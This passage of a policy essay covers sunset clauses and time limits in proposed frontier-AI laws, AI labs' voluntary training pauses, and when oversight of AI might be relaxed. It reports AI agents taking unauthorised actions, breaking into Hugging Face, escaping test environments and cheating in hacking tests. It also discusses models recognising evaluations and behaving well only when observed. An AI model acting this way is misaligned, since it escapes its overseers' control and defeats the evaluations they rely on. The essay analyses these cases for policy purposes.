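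Automatic expiry can also end a protection by accident. If a fire detector's approval runs out because the tester was ill, the people in the stadium lose a warning they may need. The system could send notices months ahead and allow one short extension that it reports to the auditor. The city might reasonably let a detector that looks only for smoke keep running while its test is late. A searchable record of everyone's movements burdens people much more, so the safer default is to stop the recording if its test is late.

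## Time limits in laws and orders on frontier AI

Like a camera permit, a government order to switch off an AI model can be set to expire automatically. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model, but each order would lapse within weeks or months unless the secretary justified it again. The bill identifies frontier models, the most capable general AI models, by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

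### How an emergency order would end

The secretary could restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give someone help with a weapon beyond what public sources could provide, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

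An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The company must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
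3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the secretary can replace it with a final order by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The final order lapses after 90 days.
5. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

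Under these deadlines, a secretary who delays loses the provisional order. If a company asks for a hearing the day after it receives the order, it must receive a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38. If there is no final order by then, the secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Suspending a model for a full year would take a final order and at least three renewals, so the secretary would have to make four written findings.

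Each order must also state the criteria for lifting it. The secretary has to rescind it, wholly or partly, once those criteria are met or once the model "would not present an imminent catastrophic risk if the order were rescinded". The second test rightly depends on the risk after the order is lifted. A model that nobody can use causes no incidents, so three months without incidents would not show whether it was safe to restore. The secretary would need other evidence, such as tests of new safeguards. Because an order can apply to particular users or purposes, the secretary could also restore access for a few vetted customers first, although the bill does not require lifting orders in stages.

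The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes the same sequence and stresses that renewal needs a new finding. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals, and its definitions make a new finding easier than it sounds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present but the disaster does not. A model that can help someone build a weapon arguably presents that risk for as long as it exists. The secretary could therefore make almost the same finding every 90 days for years.

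The secretary would also control nearly every step, from issuing the order to deciding whether the risk has passed. US presidents have similar control over renewing national emergencies, but the secretary would face more checks. Final orders and renewals would be public, apart from redactions, and Congress would receive each one within three days. A company could challenge the final order and every renewal in a federal court in Washington, but the court could overturn them only if they were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a model could be off for 45 days before any judge considered the facts.

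The orders expire, but the secretary's power to issue them has no end date, so Congress would never have to vote on renewing it.

### Restrictions outside the 90-day limit

The US government has other ways to restrict a model. In June 2026 an export-control directive led the AI developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit what companies may send or disclose to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The main export-control law expired in August 2001, but presidents kept its regulations in force for seventeen years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The law that replaced it in 2018 has no expiry date and exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. A restriction under that law lasts until officials lift it, unless they give it an end date.

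The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. No federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model by any other means if the reason was wholly or substantially that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block such an attempt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, suggests that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch.

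But an order meant to keep a model from a foreign army has a different justification, and the bill's time limits might not apply to it. An official who wanted a lasting restriction would therefore have a reason to say it was about foreign access. A court could question that explanation, but it would have to determine what officials had actually feared, probably from secret evidence.

Another bill would limit how long the government can examine a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to test for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological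 weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

That default protects companies from a review that never ends, which would amount to a ban without a decision. It also means a company could release a dangerous model because the agency lacked the staff to finish reviewing it. Agency leaders who disliked the reviews could end them in practice by leaving them unfinished, just as an agency could drop a safety rule under the 2025 energy order by not extending it. A safer version would let the agency pause the deadline when a model had failed a specific test, but not just because testing was incomplete.

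### A ban on state laws, with and without an end date

In the United States, much of the argument over time limits concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next major proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

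The expiry of this clause would have restored protective powers by letting the states regulate developers again. Companies that wanted to keep the ban would have had to win a vote in Congress, whereas under a permanent ban the states would have had to win a repeal.

MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), still objected to the draft, warning that even a three-year freeze threatened state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. When Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed the ban on state laws to disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but dropped its end date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that this would restrict states permanently.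 The two objections are consistent, because a ban can do harm by covering too much or by lasting too long.

A short term causes more trouble for new institutions than for a ban. The June draft relied on private auditors licensed by a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It authorised $100 million a year for the center, but only for 2027 to 2029. ARI expects the audit market envisaged in the later bill to take years to set up. Officials first have to write licensing rules, for which the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days, and then firms have to apply, hire engineers and learn how each developer works. If the whole scheme expired after three years, an auditor might have less than two years of assured business after getting a licence. Good engineers would have little reason to join, and Congress would have to judge the scheme on its earliest and probably worst audits.

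The end of authorised funding is less final than a sunset clause, since Congress often pays for programmes whose authorisation has run out. But a body that was not created by statute can be closed quickly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was set up in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major computer break-ins. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it in the middle of an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by law, has lasted about sixty years. These are only two cases, but they are consistent with Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute are harder to close.

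The FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for its new institutions. Its ban on state laws would take effect immediately, but the largest developers would have at least a year to publish the safety plans the bill requires, so companies could be free of some state duties before the federal ones began. The bill also doesn't tie the ban to those federal duties, so the ban could survive even if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Congress could fix both problems by having the ban on state laws on each subject begin and end with the federal duty that replaces them.

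The sponsors are already changing this part. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the aim as "to create a federal floor". The missing end date would then matter much less, because states could pass stricter laws at any time. Someone would still have to decide whether a given state law was stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises.

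The text of the revised bill was still unpublished on 29 November. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, members would have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress. In its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

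### Why a computation threshold goes out of date

What a permanent law covers can also change over time. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do.

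Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability to a third each year, while the largest training run triples in size. With invented starting figures, the numbers would change like this:

| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for the dangerous ability | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
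| Largest training run | 1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

After two years, a developer could give a model the dangerous ability with a third of the computation needed to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law would miss some dangerous models. The threshold would also be too low to identify the frontier. After three years, the largest training run would use 270 times the threshold, up from ten times now, and the law would cover many ordinary models.

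Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to watch the leading developers, they should keep raising it. If they want to watch every model with a particular dangerous ability, they should lower it as algorithms improve, at least until society has better defences against that ability.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the two aims. An official in the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years and set it to best cover models that present catastrophic risk. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but could only raise it. The Canary Institute wants Congress to let the official lower it instead.

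The one-way rule assures small developers and universities that an official cannot bring them under the law without a vote in Congress, and it guards against a regulator that keeps expanding whom it supervises. But dangerous models could fall outside the law while Congress failed to act. A compromise would let the official lower the threshold for a year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress confirmed it.

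The AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower the Act's threshold to keep up with technology, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. These individual decisions make a badly set threshold less harmful, but the Commission needs enough experts to make them.

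The Commission's power to move the threshold also has a time limit, but it renews by default. It lasts five years from August 2024 and then continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first five years are up.

### Reviews without an expiry date

Both the AI Act and SB 53 are permanent laws with review clauses. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate the whole law, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it. The Commission can propose amendments, but the law stays as it is until Parliament and the Council agree to them.

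The four-year interval is long for a technology that changes quickly. The annual review partly makes up for this, but it covers only the two lists. Article 112 also requires the Commission to evaluate a law that it helps to enforce. The Commission has better access to evidence than an outsider would, but it also has a reason to judge its own work favorably.

California's review covers less of its law but happens more often. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify that it does. The definition is meant to keep up with the most advanced models, so the review is more likely to lead to a higher threshold than a lower one. The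 legislature would have to pass any change.

The original FRONTIER Act could have made much of this review pointless, because its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the targets of its ban on state rules. California might have recommended a lower threshold and then been unable to enforce the duties attached to it. Under Trahan's revision, a lower threshold would presumably count as stricter and remain enforceable.

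### Growing danger and lasting powers

An expiry date suits a danger that is likely to shrink, but many people expect the danger from AI to grow. Suppose the expected harm is 1 unit in the first year and doubles every year. A three-year law would cover years with 1, 2 and 4 units, then expire at the start of a year with 8, which is more than the first three years combined. If Congress deadlocked over renewal, as it did over Section 702, people would lose the law's protection in that fourth year.

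This is a strong argument against putting one expiry date on a whole AI law, especially on duties to report incidents and admit auditors. It is much weaker against the 90-day limit on emergency orders, because a secretary facing a growing danger should find it easy to justify another renewal. It supports an end date for preemption, since a growing danger is a reason to let the states act again.

It is also hard to tell whether the danger is still growing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says that reports of models escaping their test environments could fall because developers train models not to try, or because models learn to try only when nobody is watching. From outside, the two might look the same. The commentary therefore argues for starting to collect reports now, while models still misbehave openly. This uncertainty also means that Congress should not make a fall in reports the condition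 for ending the duty to report. But the same uncertainty could justify keeping any AI rule forever, so supporters should state in advance what evidence would persuade them that a rule was no longer needed.

Critics of new powers worry that frightened legislators will grant them quickly and later find them hard to withdraw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after an internal test prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of some AI systems. Broadband Breakfast notes that the AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The breach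 began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

Most of the FRONTIER Act was not a reaction to the breach, because its sponsors had published their draft seven weeks earlier. The emergency orders are the exception, since the June summary does not mention them. They also give officials the most room for abuse. A secretary could use one to punish a company that had offended the president, and the company might lose weeks of business before a judge considered the evidence. The critics' worry therefore applies mainly to these orders, which resemble past security powers more than anything else in the bill does.

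Congress could respond by giving different parts of the law different terms. It could leave the reporting and auditing duties without an end date, subject to regular review, and make the power to issue emergency orders expire after, say, five years. Before voting on renewal, members could read the published orders and see whether the courts had upheld them. If the secretary had issued none, members could not tell from that alone whether the power was unnecessary.

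The companies under supervision also differ from the people most emergency powers have targeted. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would meet the bill's top-tier thresholds of more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Unlike gang suspects in Singapore, these companies can hire lawyers to contest every renewal and lobbyists to argue for repeal. An emergency order against one of them is therefore unlikely to continue simply because nobody objects. The greater risk is that the companies will persuade Congress to end useful oversight too early, because the people it protects are scattered.

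## Restrictions AI laboratories place on their own systems

AI companies can restrict their own systems without a government order, and they can usually lift the restrictions whenever they like. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work, mostly after models had done things nobody had authorised. An official who runs number-plate cameras loses almost nothing by leaving them on, but a company that holds back a model loses research time and perhaps customers, while much of the danger of lifting the restriction falls on other people. We should therefore expect companies to lift restrictions too early more often than too late.

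### Five pauses

The pauses affected different stages of a model's development. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, and in it the model is rewarded for good results. In the table, Astra is a model that OpenAI had not released as of August. METR and Redwood Research are organisations that examine AI systems for safety problems.

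| What the company paused in 2026 | Trigger | End condition announced in advance | Who decides to resume | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model (before July) | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | None | OpenAI | None disclosed |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (August) | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities | "More evidence of alignment", for the largest run only | OpenAI | METR studied the breach, not the decision to resume |
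| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI's confidence in its added safeguards | OpenAI | METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's systems but had not verified its fixes |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and high-risk training environments (August) | Models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests | Security criteria, but only for staff returning to their old jobs | Anthropic | None disclosed |
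| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Anthropic, in January at the earliest | METR is evaluating its safety practices |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. Some employees had limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and its persistence led it to take actions its users had not approved. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that can stop a session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The test was sensible, but OpenAI chose the cases and rated the misses itself, and it did not report what share of the bad actions the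 safeguards caught. The public learned of the pause on 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI had begun to restore access.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also stated a condition for the largest planned run, which would wait while smaller experiments produced more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that the models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. A more secure training environment does not show how a model behaves. OpenAI may also have had the additional evidence of alignment, but it had never said how much would be enough, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met its own condition.

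OpenAI handled the smaller jobs better, reviewing each paused workload separately and letting it resume only when it met the new security standard. The judge in Baltimore similarly released the police from one section of the decree at a time. Safety research resumed first, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The September pause lasted 11 days. The Norwegian news agency NTB, in Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, reported that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses. To test the safeguards, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents reached the live internet, and OpenAI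 fixed the faults before it resumed training on 1 October. A test that finds embarrassing faults is more credible than one that finds nothing, but OpenAI designed the test, repaired the faults and decided that the repairs were good enough.

OpenAI announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had resumed training. Training had already been running for three weeks, so any objection from outsiders in response would have come too late to prevent the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they found during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

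Anthropic's first pause followed incidents it disclosed in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own post of 31 August describes a narrower measure, a halt to external cyber evaluations and to the riskier reinforcement-learning environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before going back. Engineers who wanted to return therefore had a reason to finish the security work.

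Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" in a comment carried by the technology site tbreak. That is a little harsh, because the pauses had costs. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But that cost also gives a company a reason to decide it has done enough.

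A company that has just discovered a new kind of failure may not know how to fix it, so it can't always publish an exact end condition on the first day. It could still say who will check the repairs and when it will next report. For instance, OpenAI could have promised in September to keep training paused until METR had retested the faults, and to announce a restart a week ahead.

### What was still in force in December

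| Restriction | What would end it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access | Safeguards that "justify broader internet access" |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment by January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones | No end date, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
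| Anthropic holds back some newer models from general release | Better software for detecting misuse |

The first end condition is in OpenAI's own words, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. Anthropic has also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). These measures are not a general halt. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November.

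Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. He said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

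Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post does accept that the schedule changed. Anthropic had told investors in October, before its shares began trading, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An outsider with access to the company's plans could confirm the dates, and METR may be able to do so. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Judging whether the pause should end is harder than confirming that it took place, and Anthropic has kept that judgment for itself.

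The 14-day wait also depends on Anthropic's judgement, because safety and security work is exempt and the company decides what counts as such work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should keep up with its models, originally committed the company to pause training if it could not control a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) notes. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It promises instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

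Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In June it added that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is a serious argument, but the ease of concealment also supports Anthropic's critics, who can't see its training runs.

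Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the race they now use as an excuse. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that "the race dynamic might not have escalated" if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy of staying near the front to pull rivals towards better practices. He argues that this also pulls them towards building more powerful systems, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

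Another weakness of the new wording is that Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause, if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The obligation will not apply when competition is closest and the temptation to skip a safeguard is strongest. A promise to pause whatever rivals do would avoid this problem, but a company might break it as soon as pausing became expensive.

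Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can pause alone without having promised to, but not that Anthropic would accept a pause of six months or one that let a rival overtake it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He now wants Congress to legislate because voluntary steps will not bind everyone, which is close to what Tegmark had said the companies should have done years earlier.

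OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to an ending condition. In an essay of 22 November, described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he suggests that laboratories agree on a limit to their models' abilities and on what they must demonstrate before exceeding it. For example, they might have to develop an alternative to the current method of checking for misconduct, which is to read a model's written reasoning.

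Pachocki's proposed measures of ability include how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the error score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and he thinks unknown new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. But laboratories test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this score, so he wants to combine several measures. A ceiling on ability could go out of date, as could the computation thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act. When Pachocki published his proposal, no company had agreed to be bound by it.

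### Widening autonomy as trust grows

Most of these pauses lasted weeks, but limits on what an AI system may do without supervision could last for decades. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains the best-known statement of how such limits might end. Anthropic uses the document in training to describe the character and conduct it wants. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, because people cannot yet verify an AI system's values and reasoning well enough. Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and expects to widen the range of permitted independent action gradually, but it treats giving AI systems power that nobody could take back as a much larger step.

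The constitution sets no dates for any of this and no test for Claude to pass. It also does not name a person or body to decide when trust has grown enough. The decision is implicitly Anthropic's, since its official processes have the final say when Claude's overseers disagree.

A condition as vague as "trust" gives great power to whoever interprets it, as the Security Council's members found with Iraq's compliance. Anthropic could keep a restriction long after it had stopped being useful, or drop one too early because customers prefer software that doesn't keep asking for permission. But writing down everything in advance can also go wrong, as Oakland's 51 tasks show, and nobody knows how to measure an AI system's trustworthiness in general.

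A condition is easier to set for one kind of task. Suppose the invented city uses an AI system to cancel parking fines issued by mistake, and a clerk approves every cancellation. The city could let the system cancel small fines without approval once an outside auditor had compared 1,000 of its decisions with a clerk's and found fewer than ten serious errors. The auditor would keep checking a random one in twenty decisions, and the clerk would still approve cancellations of larger fines. The city would be withdrawing supervision in stages, and a mistake would do little harm because the city can reissue a fine.

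### When a model can recognise a test

Evidence of this kind is weaker if the system can tell a test from ordinary work. A model that has learned to behave well when it recognises a test can build up a perfect record without being safe in use. This doesn't require scheming, since training may have rewarded good conduct only in situations that look like tests.

By the rule of three, 300 independent tests without a failure suggest that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the model recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 10%. Evaluators usually don't know which tests the model recognised, or whether any went unrecognised.

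Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave several leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

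The researchers asked the models directly, so the result shows what the models could recognise, but doesn't measure how often they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The result covers models from early 2025, and later models may well be better at this, since they are better at most things.

This affects how we should read some of OpenAI's evidence for releasing Astra. OpenAI set up simulated hacking tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That may be a large improvement, but if Astra recognised that it was being tested, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so it also monitors models at work.

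Monitoring raises the warehouse problem again, however, because a model that behaves well under constant observation might behave differently without it. A developer can learn something by no longer requiring prior approval for low-stakes tasks while keeping a record to review later. But the record shows only how the model acts when it doesn't need approval, so the developer still doesn't know how it would act if nobody were recording it.

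### If the systems have interests of their own

So far these restrictions have burdened companies and their customers. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, 2025) asks whether they might also burden the AI systems. It starts from the possibility that some systems will soon have morally relevant interests, perhaps because they are conscious or have goals of their own. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. Doing the same to a human or an animal would raise serious ethical questions, so if the systems have interests, some safety measures could wrong them. The paper finds a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI systems. It calls on developers to look for measures that serve both aims and to make careful trade-offs where none exist,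 but it does not argue for giving up safety measures.

OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, which is closer surveillance than any prison can impose on an inmate. But it is unclear that this would harm a system, even if it had interests. People value privacy partly because others can use what they learn to shame or punish them, and an AI system might not care about being shamed or punished. The consequences of monitoring, such as retraining that changes what the system wants, might harm it far more.

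The usual reply is that AI systems' interests are uncertain, since nobody has shown that any AI system can suffer, while the risks to people are already here. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Relaxing oversight whenever a system objected would also be dangerous, because it could teach systems to object.

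For now this reply is convincing on whether to monitor powerful models at all, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the question, because uncertain burdens still count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has interests, and a restriction would do it 10 units of harm if it does. The expected burden is 0.1 units for one system and 100,000 units for a million copies. These figures are invented, and different guesses would make the total trivial or enormous. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer choosing between two equally effective safeguards should prefer the one that would do less harm if the system has interests.

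The company making that choice has a conflict of interest, because it profits from the system's work and would lose money if it had to treat the system as more than a tool. The same company trained the system to talk about itself, so asking the system is not a reliable check. Research into what happens inside a model might eventually help with both safety and welfare, by showing whether the model is planning something harmful and whether it has anything like distress. But that research would require very close surveillance of the model.
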